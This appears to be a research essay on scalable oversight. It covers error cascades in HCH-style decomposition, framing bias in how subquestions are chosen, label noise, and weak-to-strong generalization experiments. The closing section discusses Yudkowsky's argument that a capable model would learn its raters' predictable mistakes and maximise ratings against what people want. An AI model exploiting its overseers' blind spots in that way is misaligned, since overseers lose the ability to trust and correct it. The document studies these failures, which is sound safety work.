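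Societies also learn from outcomes. If a new tram attracts fewer passengers than forecast, the next forecast is more modest. The copies in HCH can look up the record of earlier trams, but they answer the official before anyone has laid the track for this one. It's hard to say how much of a society's self-correction comes from procedures and how much from disagreement and experience. For blind spots and errors of values, disagreement and experience probably account for most of the correction, and HCH has very little of either.

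### Early experiments

The 2018 tests of iterated amplification used an algorithm in place of a person, so there was no human bias to correct. Errors still built up with depth. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of recursion because several subanswers all had to be right. Christiano and colleagues also built checks into some of the decompositions. When finding the shortest path through a network, the algorithm tested whether the suggested next point was connected to the current one, and answered with a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent. These checks worked because the algorithm could look up any connection and always got a correct answer.

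In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought reported an experiment on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with a tree of subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step. Participants who had not read the review then judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, and collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees.

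Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% for one level and 51% for rejecting every claim. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, because a single doubtful step was enough to reject a claim.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and a different choice gave 59%. The experiment also did not establish that two levels work better than one.

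Participants tended to believe what they read, and their average ratings were mostly above 50% even for false claims. Averaging more of their ratings would have kept this bias. The rule with the best cut-offs instead rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. So a rule for combining answers can offset a shared bias, but Ought needed the experts' answers to find the right rule.

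Ought also examined nine false claims that got through under a different cut-off. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, some steps were still too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but the subclaims covered the politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, and together they seemed sufficient. The opposing expert could only quote from the review, and could not use a quotation to show that evidence was missing.

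A 2018 programming relay, to which Ought's team contributed, had a similar problem. Volunteers each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to the next person. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, of 41 people, a bug in one line of code survived to the end. Ten minutes was probably too short to both understand the program and find the bug, so the time limit, which was meant to keep each task simple, made it harder for people to correct each other's mistakes.

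In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to a task with no single right answer. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. The raters had not read the whole book, which made the data more than 50 times cheaper to collect. The best model matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of books. More often it left out important details or missed the broader context.

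Some of these faults travelled upwards. One model's eight-sentence summary of Barack Obama's memoir included two sentences about a woman with breast cancer but none about his winning the presidency. A detail that looks important within one chapter can reach the final summary if nobody compares it with the rest of the book. Wu and colleagues also found that more training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up, so the quality of the lowest-level summaries mattered.

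Training scored each summary separately, so a section summary was not penalized for misleading the next level. Someone who rated the higher summary without the original text could not have noticed an omission anyway. But a person with access to the tree could trace an isolated fact back to its source, which is easier than working out a single large model's reasoning.

### Error cascades in recent AI systems

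Developers now build systems that divide a task among several language models. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports that these systems often fail to beat a strong single model reliably, and traces many of their failures to hand-offs between models. It proposes a module that generates clarifying questions at the hand-off. This should help when the second model has misinterpreted the first model's output, but not when both models share the same error, because then there is no misunderstanding between them to clear up.

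Models also seem to be bad at checking the answers they receive. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might sanity-check a dubious result, while a model typically accepts it and builds on it. Models can also fail at easy tasks while doing well on hard ones, so it is hard to guess which answers to recheck. If this is right, a tree of today's models would catch fewer errors than a tree of people who are equally accurate on each question.

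*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how one false claim can become the consensus of a whole group of models. It counts a model as having adopted the claim only when the model relies on it as a premise, since merely repeating it does no harm. Searching the text for the claim can miss this, because a model may paraphrase the claim or rely on it without stating it. The group counts as having failed only when the false consensus is stable, meaning that further rounds of discussion no longer correct it.

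*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a ratio that is below one when a chain of models reduces error and above one when the chain amplifies it. Each model receives the original question and all the earlier answers, then writes an updated answer. The method scores answers by comparing them with reference material and having another language model judge them. When there is little reference material, the score depends more on the judging model, and a bias that this model shares with the chain would not show up in the ratio.

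The most encouraging result concerns very long chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. It also treats a badly formatted answer as a warning that the reasoning behind it may be wrong. To have even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, a system must err less than once in 1.4 million steps, so early correction can achieve a lot. But the method could succeed only if there was no step on which the model was reliably wrong in a way that the correction missed. Reporting zero errors also requires a way to tell right steps from wrong ones, which exists for a puzzle with fixed rules but not for most of the official's questions about the tram.

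## How the choice of subquestions carries a framing bias

A tree of copies can return a wrong answer even if every copy answers its subquestion correctly. Whoever splits the question decides what the copies look into, and no copy examines what the subquestions leave out. A split can also count the same thing twice or compare a plan with the wrong alternative. Making the copies more careful doesn't fix these problems, because their answers are already correct.

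### One question under two decompositions

Suppose the city official asks whether a tram line is worth building. This time, if anybody mentioned the tenants who would have to move, the official would count them. The question can be split by type of effect (time saved, cleaner air, cost) or by who is affected (passengers, drivers, residents, taxpayers). All the figures below are correct and are in millions of euros a year.

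| Subquestion | Split by effect | Split by people |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by passengers | +70 | +70 |
| Time saved by drivers | +20 | +20 |
| Cleaner air for residents | +10 | +10 |
| Losses of tenants who have to move | not asked | −30 |
| Cost to taxpayers | −80 | −80 |
| **Total** | **+20** | **−10** |

The answer favours the line when the question is split by effect and goes against it when the split is by people. The official has nothing against tenants, but doesn't think of them when working from a list headed "time, air and cost".

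Now add a subquestion about house prices to the split by effect. The line raises them by the equivalent of 25 million a year, which is true, but buyers pay more for those homes because trips from them have become quicker, and the split has already counted the time saved. The total rises to +45. For a sum like this one,

error of the total = errors in the subanswers − value of what the split omits + value of what it counts twice.

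Here that comes to 0 − (−30) + 25, or 55 million too high. Having several copies vote on each subquestion reduces only the errors in the subanswers, which were already zero.

Both splits also compare the line with leaving the streets as they are. If the city could run express buses with a net gain of 30 million a year, the buses would be the better choice even if the line's total of +20 were correct. A copy who counts tram passengers cannot discover this.

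### Why people overlook a missing branch

The official might notice the gap when reading the subanswers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested a similar possibility in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and theirs covered the reasons why a car might fail to start. The same three researchers give the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

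One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. All the trees had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
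|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" if students had allowed for the gaps | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. In a second experiment, people given a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of construction risks could make a tram project look safer in the same way.

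Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, assigned 21.5% to "other" when they should have assigned 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, but they did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved 16%. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so the difference from students is uncertain, and the mechanics still left out more than half of the missing share.

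### Extra weight for whatever the list names

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general account of such effects. On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Listing the possibilities a description covers ("unpacking" it) raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers that probability. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

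People may assume that a researcher who names heart disease has a reason for doing so. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of that person's phone number. People couldn't take the digit as a hint from the researchers, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

Another explanation starts from equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people begin by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. Their five studies found this for separate events and for continuous quantities. Knowledge of the subject weakened the effect, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*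 models judgment as a mixture of the two ingredients. In a simple version with n listed possibilities,

judged probability = w × own belief + (1 − w)/n,

where w is the weight on what the person actually believes. Suppose the official believes that there is a 5% chance that a lawsuit will be the main cause of delay, and w is 0.7. On a list of four causes, the official will say 11%, and on a list of ten, 6.5%.

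The two explanations call for different remedies, since a reminder can fix forgetting but not a pull towards equal shares. The car data suggest that this pull can't fully explain the bias. On the full tree, equal shares would give "other" and the three named branches that the shortened tree omits a total of 4/7, or 57%. On the shortened tree, "other" would get 25%. So the pull can shift the answer by 32 points at most, and only if people ignore their own beliefs completely. The students' answers were off by 33 and 38 points, even though their estimates on the full tree ranged from 5% to 26% and so were far from equal. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that relying on what comes easily to mind is a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories add to the problem. Fox and Clemen argue that these older explanations can't fully account for their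 own findings either. People probably both forget and lean towards equal shares.

The wording of a subquestion can pull answers toward equal shares even when it lists no options. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. Across three such pairs of questions, 49% of people who read the many-sided wording gave exactly the equal-share answer, compared with 19% of those who read the two-sided wording. In another study, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting the job. The median was 40% with one wording and 23% with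 the other.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the scenarios, including the job candidate one, though it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in one of the three pairs of questions or in a study of real bets. The effect is probably real but smaller than the early figures suggest.

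Similar effects occur when people divide money. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of beneficiaries changed how much each received, though less so among people with strong preferences. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a college community gave more aid to poorer households, but the amount for households earning $75,000 or less depended heavily on the boundaries of the form's income brackets.

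Suppose the official divides a compensation fund among tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners. Equal shares would give tenants a third of the fund. If the list split tenants into three groups (elderly people, families and single people), equal shares would give them three fifths. Anyone who saw only the result might think the official had carefully judged that tenants deserve that much.

### When splitting an estimate improves it

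The official could guess the number of tram trips per year directly. Or copies could estimate the number of people living near the line, the share who commute, the share of commuters who would take the tram and the trips each would make, and the official could multiply the four. If the direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and each of the four estimates is independently wrong by a factor of 1.3, the product is wrong by a factor of about 1.7. But if each estimate is wrong by a factor of 2, the product is wrong by a factor of about 4, which is worse than the direct guess. So splitting the question helps if people know the pieces much better than the whole.

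Biases in the same direction also multiply, so ten factors that are each 20% too high give a product about six times the true value.

Whether unpacking a question makes the answer more accurate also depends on the direction of the original error. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions in a study about travel. Raising an estimate improves it only if it was too low.

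A developer also can't count on unpacking to raise the judged probability of an event. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events and did not find the effect that support theory predicts. They were testing the idea that people interpret a category in terms of its typical members. If so, naming a typical member adds little, because people already had it in mind.

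In the estimates of causes of death that Slovic and colleagues report, splitting the question about cancer would have made the answer less accurate. People put deaths from all cancers in the United States at about 46,000 a year, when the true figure was 328,000. Their separate estimates for leukaemia and for breast, lung and stomach cancer add up to about 18,500. Those four accounted for about two thirds of cancer deaths, so scaling the sum up to all cancers gives about 28,000, which is further from the true figure than the direct estimate. Participants judged each cause separately and weren't asked to add up their estimates, so this is only a rough guide to what a tree of subquestions would produce.

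Sometimes the form of a subquestion matters more than the number of subquestions. Fischhoff and MacGregor, as reported by Slovic and colleagues, asked people for the same death rates in different ways. When people estimated how many of every 100,000 heart attack patients die, the average answer was about 13,000, close to the true 16,250. When they estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies, their answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000.

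No form of the question was best for every disease. For influenza, the true rate was 1 in 100,000, and the direct question produced 393. Telling people how many had caught influenza and asking how many of them died produced 6. For heart attacks, that same form produced 3,666, which was far worse than the direct question. A developer who tested one form on influenza and then used it for every disease would have improved some answers and made others worse.

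### Who chooses the split

If a person writes the subquestions, some of what they leave out varies from day to day. The official may think of tenants after reading about an eviction and forget them a month later.

If H′, the model of the person in Christiano and colleagues' scheme, writes the subquestions instead, a seemingly technical setting, how it samples them, can make an intermittent omission permanent. Suppose the official asks about tenants in 30% of transport questions. If H′ always produces the list it considers most likely, tenants will probably disappear from every list, because most of the official's own lists left them out. If H′ instead draws lists at random in proportion to their probability, tenants will appear in about 30% of them.

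A developer could instead use a fixed template with the same subquestions for every project. A gap in the template affects every project. But outsiders can read the template once and object, and one correction fixes every later answer. The gaps may also reflect the habits of whoever designed the template rather than the overseer's, because, as Fox and Clemen point out, analysts have considerable discretion over how to ask people for probabilities.

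Copies lower in the tree can rarely repair a bad split. A copy asked how many minutes a passenger will save per trip may complain that the question is vague, but can't know that nobody asked about tenants. Hiding the larger question from copies, as Christiano recommends, makes this worse. Passing the whole question down would let copies object to the split, but would also show them the promoter's brochure and whatever else biased the official.

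A compromise is to show one copy the full list of subquestions, but not the brochure, and ask it only what the list leaves out. The mechanics were in much the same position with the car problem, though, since they saw the whole tree and were warned that it was probably incomplete.

### Comparing several splits

Developers could also ask several copies to split the question independently and then compare the results. In the tram example, the totals of +20 and −10 differ by the 30 million that tenants lose, so an item-by-item comparison shows the cause. Merging the two lists and removing duplicates is more useful than averaging the totals, which would give +5 and still favour the tram line.

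Merging has an advantage over voting. If only one copy gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, it is outvoted, but if only one copy thinks of the tenants, they still go on the merged list, and the other copies can then see that they matter. If the official thinks of tenants half the time, five independent attempts will all miss them only about 3% of the time, but more attempts don't help if the official never thinks of them.

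Using different people to write the splits helps more, provided they don't all overlook the same things. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of newspapers in Oregon and Massachusetts. Both reported many homicides and accidents and very few deaths from disease, and across 41 causes of death their counts correlated at 0.97. People's estimates of how common each cause was closely followed the coverage, though the papers may have reflected public opinion as well as shaping it. Two officials from opposite coasts could easily have written the same incomplete list of dangers independently. A tenants' association would be more likely than a second official to write a different list.

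Comparing answers across lists can also measure the pull towards equal shares. Suppose copies of the official say 11% for the lawsuit when it is one of four possible causes of delay, and 6.5% when it is one of ten. In the mixture model, the 4.5-point difference equals (1 − w)(1/4 − 1/10), so w is 0.7 and the underlying belief is 5%. This works only if w is the same for both lists and the model is right, and the car data suggest that forgetting also affects the answers. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's upper and lower estimates also depend on the list, so asking for a range instead of a single figure is no substitute for the comparison.

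It isn't known how much rewording the subquestions would change the answers of a full oversight procedure. UK AISI notes that these procedures depend on small changes in the input not drastically changing the output. It proposes experiments with people to test this, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

### Naming what is missing and proposing another split

Requiring every split to end with the question "what is missing?" would probably achieve little by itself, since an empty box for "other" achieved little in the car experiments, even with a warning attached. It may help more to make a copy name specific missing items before anyone estimates their weight because, according to support theory, "other" looks larger once people see what it contains. But a long list of far-fetched items could make it look too large. The copy can also name only what comes to mind, so the official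 who never thinks of tenants will leave them out of this branch as well. A pointed question, such as who would be worse off if the line opened, is more likely to bring them up, but whoever writes it must already suspect that somebody would be.

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for the gap, but the rules must let them raise it. If the opponent may only challenge subanswers, they can't fault the split by effect, because all its subanswers are true. Ought's opposing experts, who could only add quotations, faced a similar limit. The opponent therefore needs the right to add a subquestion or propose a new split.

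That right makes manipulation possible. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Take a judge with w = 0.7 who believes that one of four considerations deserves 20% of the weight. Shown as a single item, it gets 21.5%. If a debater splits it into three, making six items in all, the three pieces together get 29%. Both debaters would learn to split their own points and combine the other side's. The judge could decide once under each side's split to see whether the split changed the verdict, but would still have to choose between the splits.

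Splitting a problem differently can remove some omissions. Early DC-10 airliners failed in flight because their designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Splitting the problem by component could have produced correct answers about the cargo compartment and the controls but still missed the link between them. Splitting it by sequence of events, by asking what happens next after each failure, would have been more likely to reveal that link.

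Splitting the question differently doesn't help when nobody has thought of the missing consideration. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the insecticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered its possible side effects. Experts at the time could have divided the question of its safety in many ways, and an opponent with the same knowledge could have proposed another, without any of the lists including those effects.

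## What a strong learner inherits from flawed labels

Distillation trains a model to reproduce a tree's answers, but the model may not inherit every bias in them. Models trained on flawed labels are often more accurate than the labels, and they sometimes lose systematic errors as well as random ones. Which errors disappear depends on where they occur and what the model can learn.

Researchers call the trained model the student. Its supervisor is whatever produces the labels, which can be the overseer, a tree of copies, or a smaller model.

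### Two supervisors who are both 90% accurate

Suppose a city wants a model that decides which of thousands of possible tram stops are worth building. Two supervisors label example stops yes or no. The careless supervisor always knows the right answer but flips one label in ten at random. The biased supervisor is wrong about every stop beside a street market and right about all the others. Stops beside street markets make up a tenth of the examples.

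The careless supervisor's errors average out. Among similar stops with the same right answer, about nine labels in ten are right, so a student that follows the majority of eleven such labels is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The biased supervisor's labels for market stops all give the same wrong answer, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

The true rule matches 90% of either supervisor's labels. No rule will, on average, match more of the careless supervisor's new labels, because nothing about a stop predicts which labels get flipped. But a rule that is wrong at markets and right everywhere else matches 100% of the biased supervisor's labels, so training favours it over the true rule. If the developer holds back some of the biased supervisor's labels as a test, a student that has copied the market error also scores higher, at 100% compared with 90% for a student that has learned the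 true rule.

Training on many labels therefore works much like a majority vote over similar cases, but the student determines which cases are similar. A student that couldn't tell market stops from other stops would follow the 90% majority on all of them and get the market stops right.

### How much label noise a student tolerates

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images. On handwritten digits, a network got more than 90% of test images right with 100 random labels for every correct one. On small photographs in ten categories, another network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

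Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, the right digit is still the most common label. About ten of the random labels are right by chance, so the right digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about ten. Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise towards one particular wrong digit. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the right one, at which point even a student that had learned the label frequencies perfectly could only pick between the two at random.

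Noise also raises the amount of data a student needs. With ten noisy labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 examples in all, to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. With fifty, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 examples.

In these experiments, the wrong label could depend on which digit was shown but not on how it was drawn. That assumption covers someone who occasionally mistakes a seven for a one, but not someone who misreads every seven with a crossbar. Most sevens may still get the right label in the second case, but every seven with a crossbar gets a wrong one, and a network can detect the crossbar, so it could learn the error.

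People's ratings of AI answers also break the assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that the noise in these ratings typically depends on the prompt, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. More data can still overcome this noise if most raters prefer the better answer on every kind of prompt, but not if most of them prefer the worse answer on some recognisable kind.

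### Errors the student cannot express

A student can also lose an error that is perfectly regular, provided it has no way to represent it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the student's remaining disagreement with the labels after training, and all three quantities are mean squared differences.

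In the proof, each possible set of answers to all the questions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their answers. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor among those it can reach. If the reachable points form a convex set (one with no dents or holes) and the truth is among them, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

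Suppose the city official's estimates of the benefits of tram lines are typically off by 5 million euros, for two unrelated reasons. The official overestimates the benefits of long lines and underestimates those of short ones, which alone would cause a typical error of 3 million. The official also goes too high after reading a glossy brochure and too low after a dull one, which alone would cause a typical error of 4 million. (The squares add up: 9 + 16 = 25.) A student that sees each line's length but not the brochure can reproduce only the error about length. Its misfit is 16 and its squared error is 25 − 16 = 9, so it is typically off by 3 million. If the student also sees the brochures, it can learn both errors, and then its misfit falls to zero and it is typically off by 5 million, like the official. Because a constant is the easiest thing to learn, almost any student would inherit the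 error of an official who is 25 million too high on every line.

The result assumes that the student can represent the truth, that its reachable answers form a convex set, and that it finds the best fit on unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that allows small departures from the first and last assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth but don't explain why, in practice, the gain usually requires a larger student. A larger student can represent more of the truth but also more of the supervisor's mistakes.

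For students that can't fully represent the truth, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple class of linear learners. The supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out. Then

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if most of their error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if most of it lies inside.

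An overseer without ground truth can't tell whether training a student on its labels will increase or reduce the error. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which a developer sees the same labels and the same student, with a misfit of 1 between them. Training raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. The inequality from Charikar and colleagues would guarantee a reduction of at least 1 in both, but it doesn't apply because the student can't represent the truth in either world. Comparing several supervisors doesn't settle the matter, because it can't reveal an error they all share.

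In other mathematical models too, students can correct systematic as well as random error. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and use its own earlier training for features the supervisor can't capture. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find improvements whether bias or variance dominates the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a case where the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

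"Bias" in these models means the error of a simple statistical model that can't fit the truth or is constrained from fitting it. It isn't obvious that an overseer's fondness for trams behaves the same way.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Even when a student can represent a supervisor's mistake, copying it may make the student match fewer labels overall. Suppose a student tends to treat similar cases alike, and a wrongly labelled case has three correctly labelled neighbours. If the student copies the wrong label, it will probably get the three neighbours wrong as well, so it matches more labels by disagreeing with the supervisor on that one case.

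Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stated this as a theorem and tested it on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by giving all its weight to those two words. Their student instead used SentenceBERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule mislabelled 11%, while the student mislabelled only 4% in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive ones, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student 35%.

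The theorem suggests why the student corrected one class and not the other. Let α be the supervisor's error rate in a class and *d* the share of cases on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Let *c* measure how widely the neighbours of correctly labelled cases spread among the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label,

student's error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*).

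For the positive reviews, *d* was 0.29 and *c* about 0.50, so the bound is 37%, which does not guarantee any correction. For the negative reviews, *d* was 0.12 and *c* about 0.85, so the bound is 9%, or 5% in a tighter version.

The theorem requires the supervisor to be right about more than half of each class, the student to treat most neighbours alike, and the wrong labels to be scattered among right ones. If a student represents market stops as a separate group, the neighbours of a market stop are other market stops, which all have wrong labels. The student then repeats the biased supervisor's error, even though 90% of all labels are right.

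### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models far more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the larger model has recovered half of the performance gap.

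On 22 language tasks, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like learning an overseer's judgment, students usually recovered only about 10%.

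Burns and colleagues then added an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. The method also depends on the student's predictions being better than the labels. If the student shares the supervisor's bias, added confidence should entrench that bias.

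The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that point requires correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

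Burns and colleagues also varied the type of label error while holding label accuracy fixed. In one test on science questions, the student was a simple classifier that used all of a language model's features, while the supervisor used only some of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When random flips replaced the supervisor's errors, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of one of these easily copied supervisors, the student removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

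In another test, students learned from labels that were correct except on the longest questions, where they were flipped. The students picked up this error much faster than they picked up a weak model's natural mistakes. Writing the supervisor's answer into every question made copying trivial, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

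These tests suggest that the encouraging results depended partly on errors that were hard to copy. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had little reason to have learned what errors small language models make, whereas a future model will probably have learned a great deal about the errors people make. Their students had also been trained on human writing about the tasks, so the labels may only have had to bring out knowledge that was already there. A model that has to surpass human judgment may not have seen the answers in training.

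### Experiments since 2025

Random errors can do more harm than systematic ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared model-generated labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The researchers put the labelled examples into the prompts of Llama models instead of training on them, and the model-generated labels always did substantially better. The researchers suspect that these labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors have less chance to average out.

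But labels that agree with the student's existing mistakes can't correct them. *SIMIT* (2026), on models that train themselves on unlabelled test questions, measures whether wrong labels fall on questions the model already gets wrong. According to the paper, this matters because noise unrelated to the input leaves the best answer unchanged, while errors concentrated on the model's own failures reinforce those failures as training continues. In iterated amplification, the student is meant to resemble the overseer, so the overseer's errors are likely to be concentrated on the student's own failures.

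A systematic error can also be harmless if it doesn't affect what the student needs to learn. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, on ratings with different kinds of noise. A systematic shift in the ratings made almost no difference. By contrast, the score on one benchmark fell from 0.804 to 0.757 when the share of labels replaced with random ones rose from a quarter to half. The benchmarks test whether a model ranks a better answer above a worse one, and a rater who is equally generous to every answer still ranks them correctly. Similarly, an official who adds 25 million to the figure for every tram line does no harm if the city only wants to know which line is best, but one who favours trams over buses would distort a comparison between the two.

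Where the error does affect the ranking or the label, adding weak labels or using a better student eventually stops helping. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) considers medical images labelled by a general-purpose AI model. It divides the student's error into scatter, which any additional labels reduce, and a systematic part, which only correct labels reduce. With unlimited weak labels and few correct ones, the theory predicts the same error floor for every student able to represent the labelling model's mistakes.

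Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model may become confidently wrong on examples in its weak supervisor's blind spots. Average accuracy can hide how confident the model is in these inherited mistakes, so they measure both confidence and accuracy in four training pipelines based on human or AI feedback.

### Would a capable learner copy its raters' mistakes?

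Eliezer Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of a rating includes the rater's mistakes. A learner that becomes good enough at predicting ratings will learn those mistakes, and what it learns will differ systematically from what people want. His conclusion that this is fatal also requires a powerful system that maximises the ratings, rather than one that only learns to predict them.

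The label noise experiments support Yudkowsky's argument, although one reply to it cites them as evidence that biased ratings should reduce accuracy only a little. A network can learn digits when bad labels vastly outnumber good ones, but only while the right label remains the most common one. Yudkowsky is describing recognisable classes of cases in which most raters choose the wrong answer. The experiments imply that the network will learn the wrong answer for those classes.

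A better reply is that a language model may begin training with such a strong idea of what people want that adopting it is the simplest way to fit their feedback (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026). The model would then treat the raters' mistakes as exceptions not worth learning. This explanation fits both the finding that larger students copied fewer errors and the success of the confidence loss.

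However, very little data may be enough to overcome a strong starting belief. Suppose a student considers the market error a million times less likely than the truth, and assumes that one label in ten is wrong at random. Each wrong label on a market stop is nine times as likely under the market error as under the truth (0.9 against 0.1), so seven of them multiply the odds in its favour by 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. The biased supervisor produces seven such labels in about 70 examples. If the student had started at a billion to one, ten such labels would have been enough. The careless supervisor labels nine in ten market stops correctly, so the evidence soon favours the truth.

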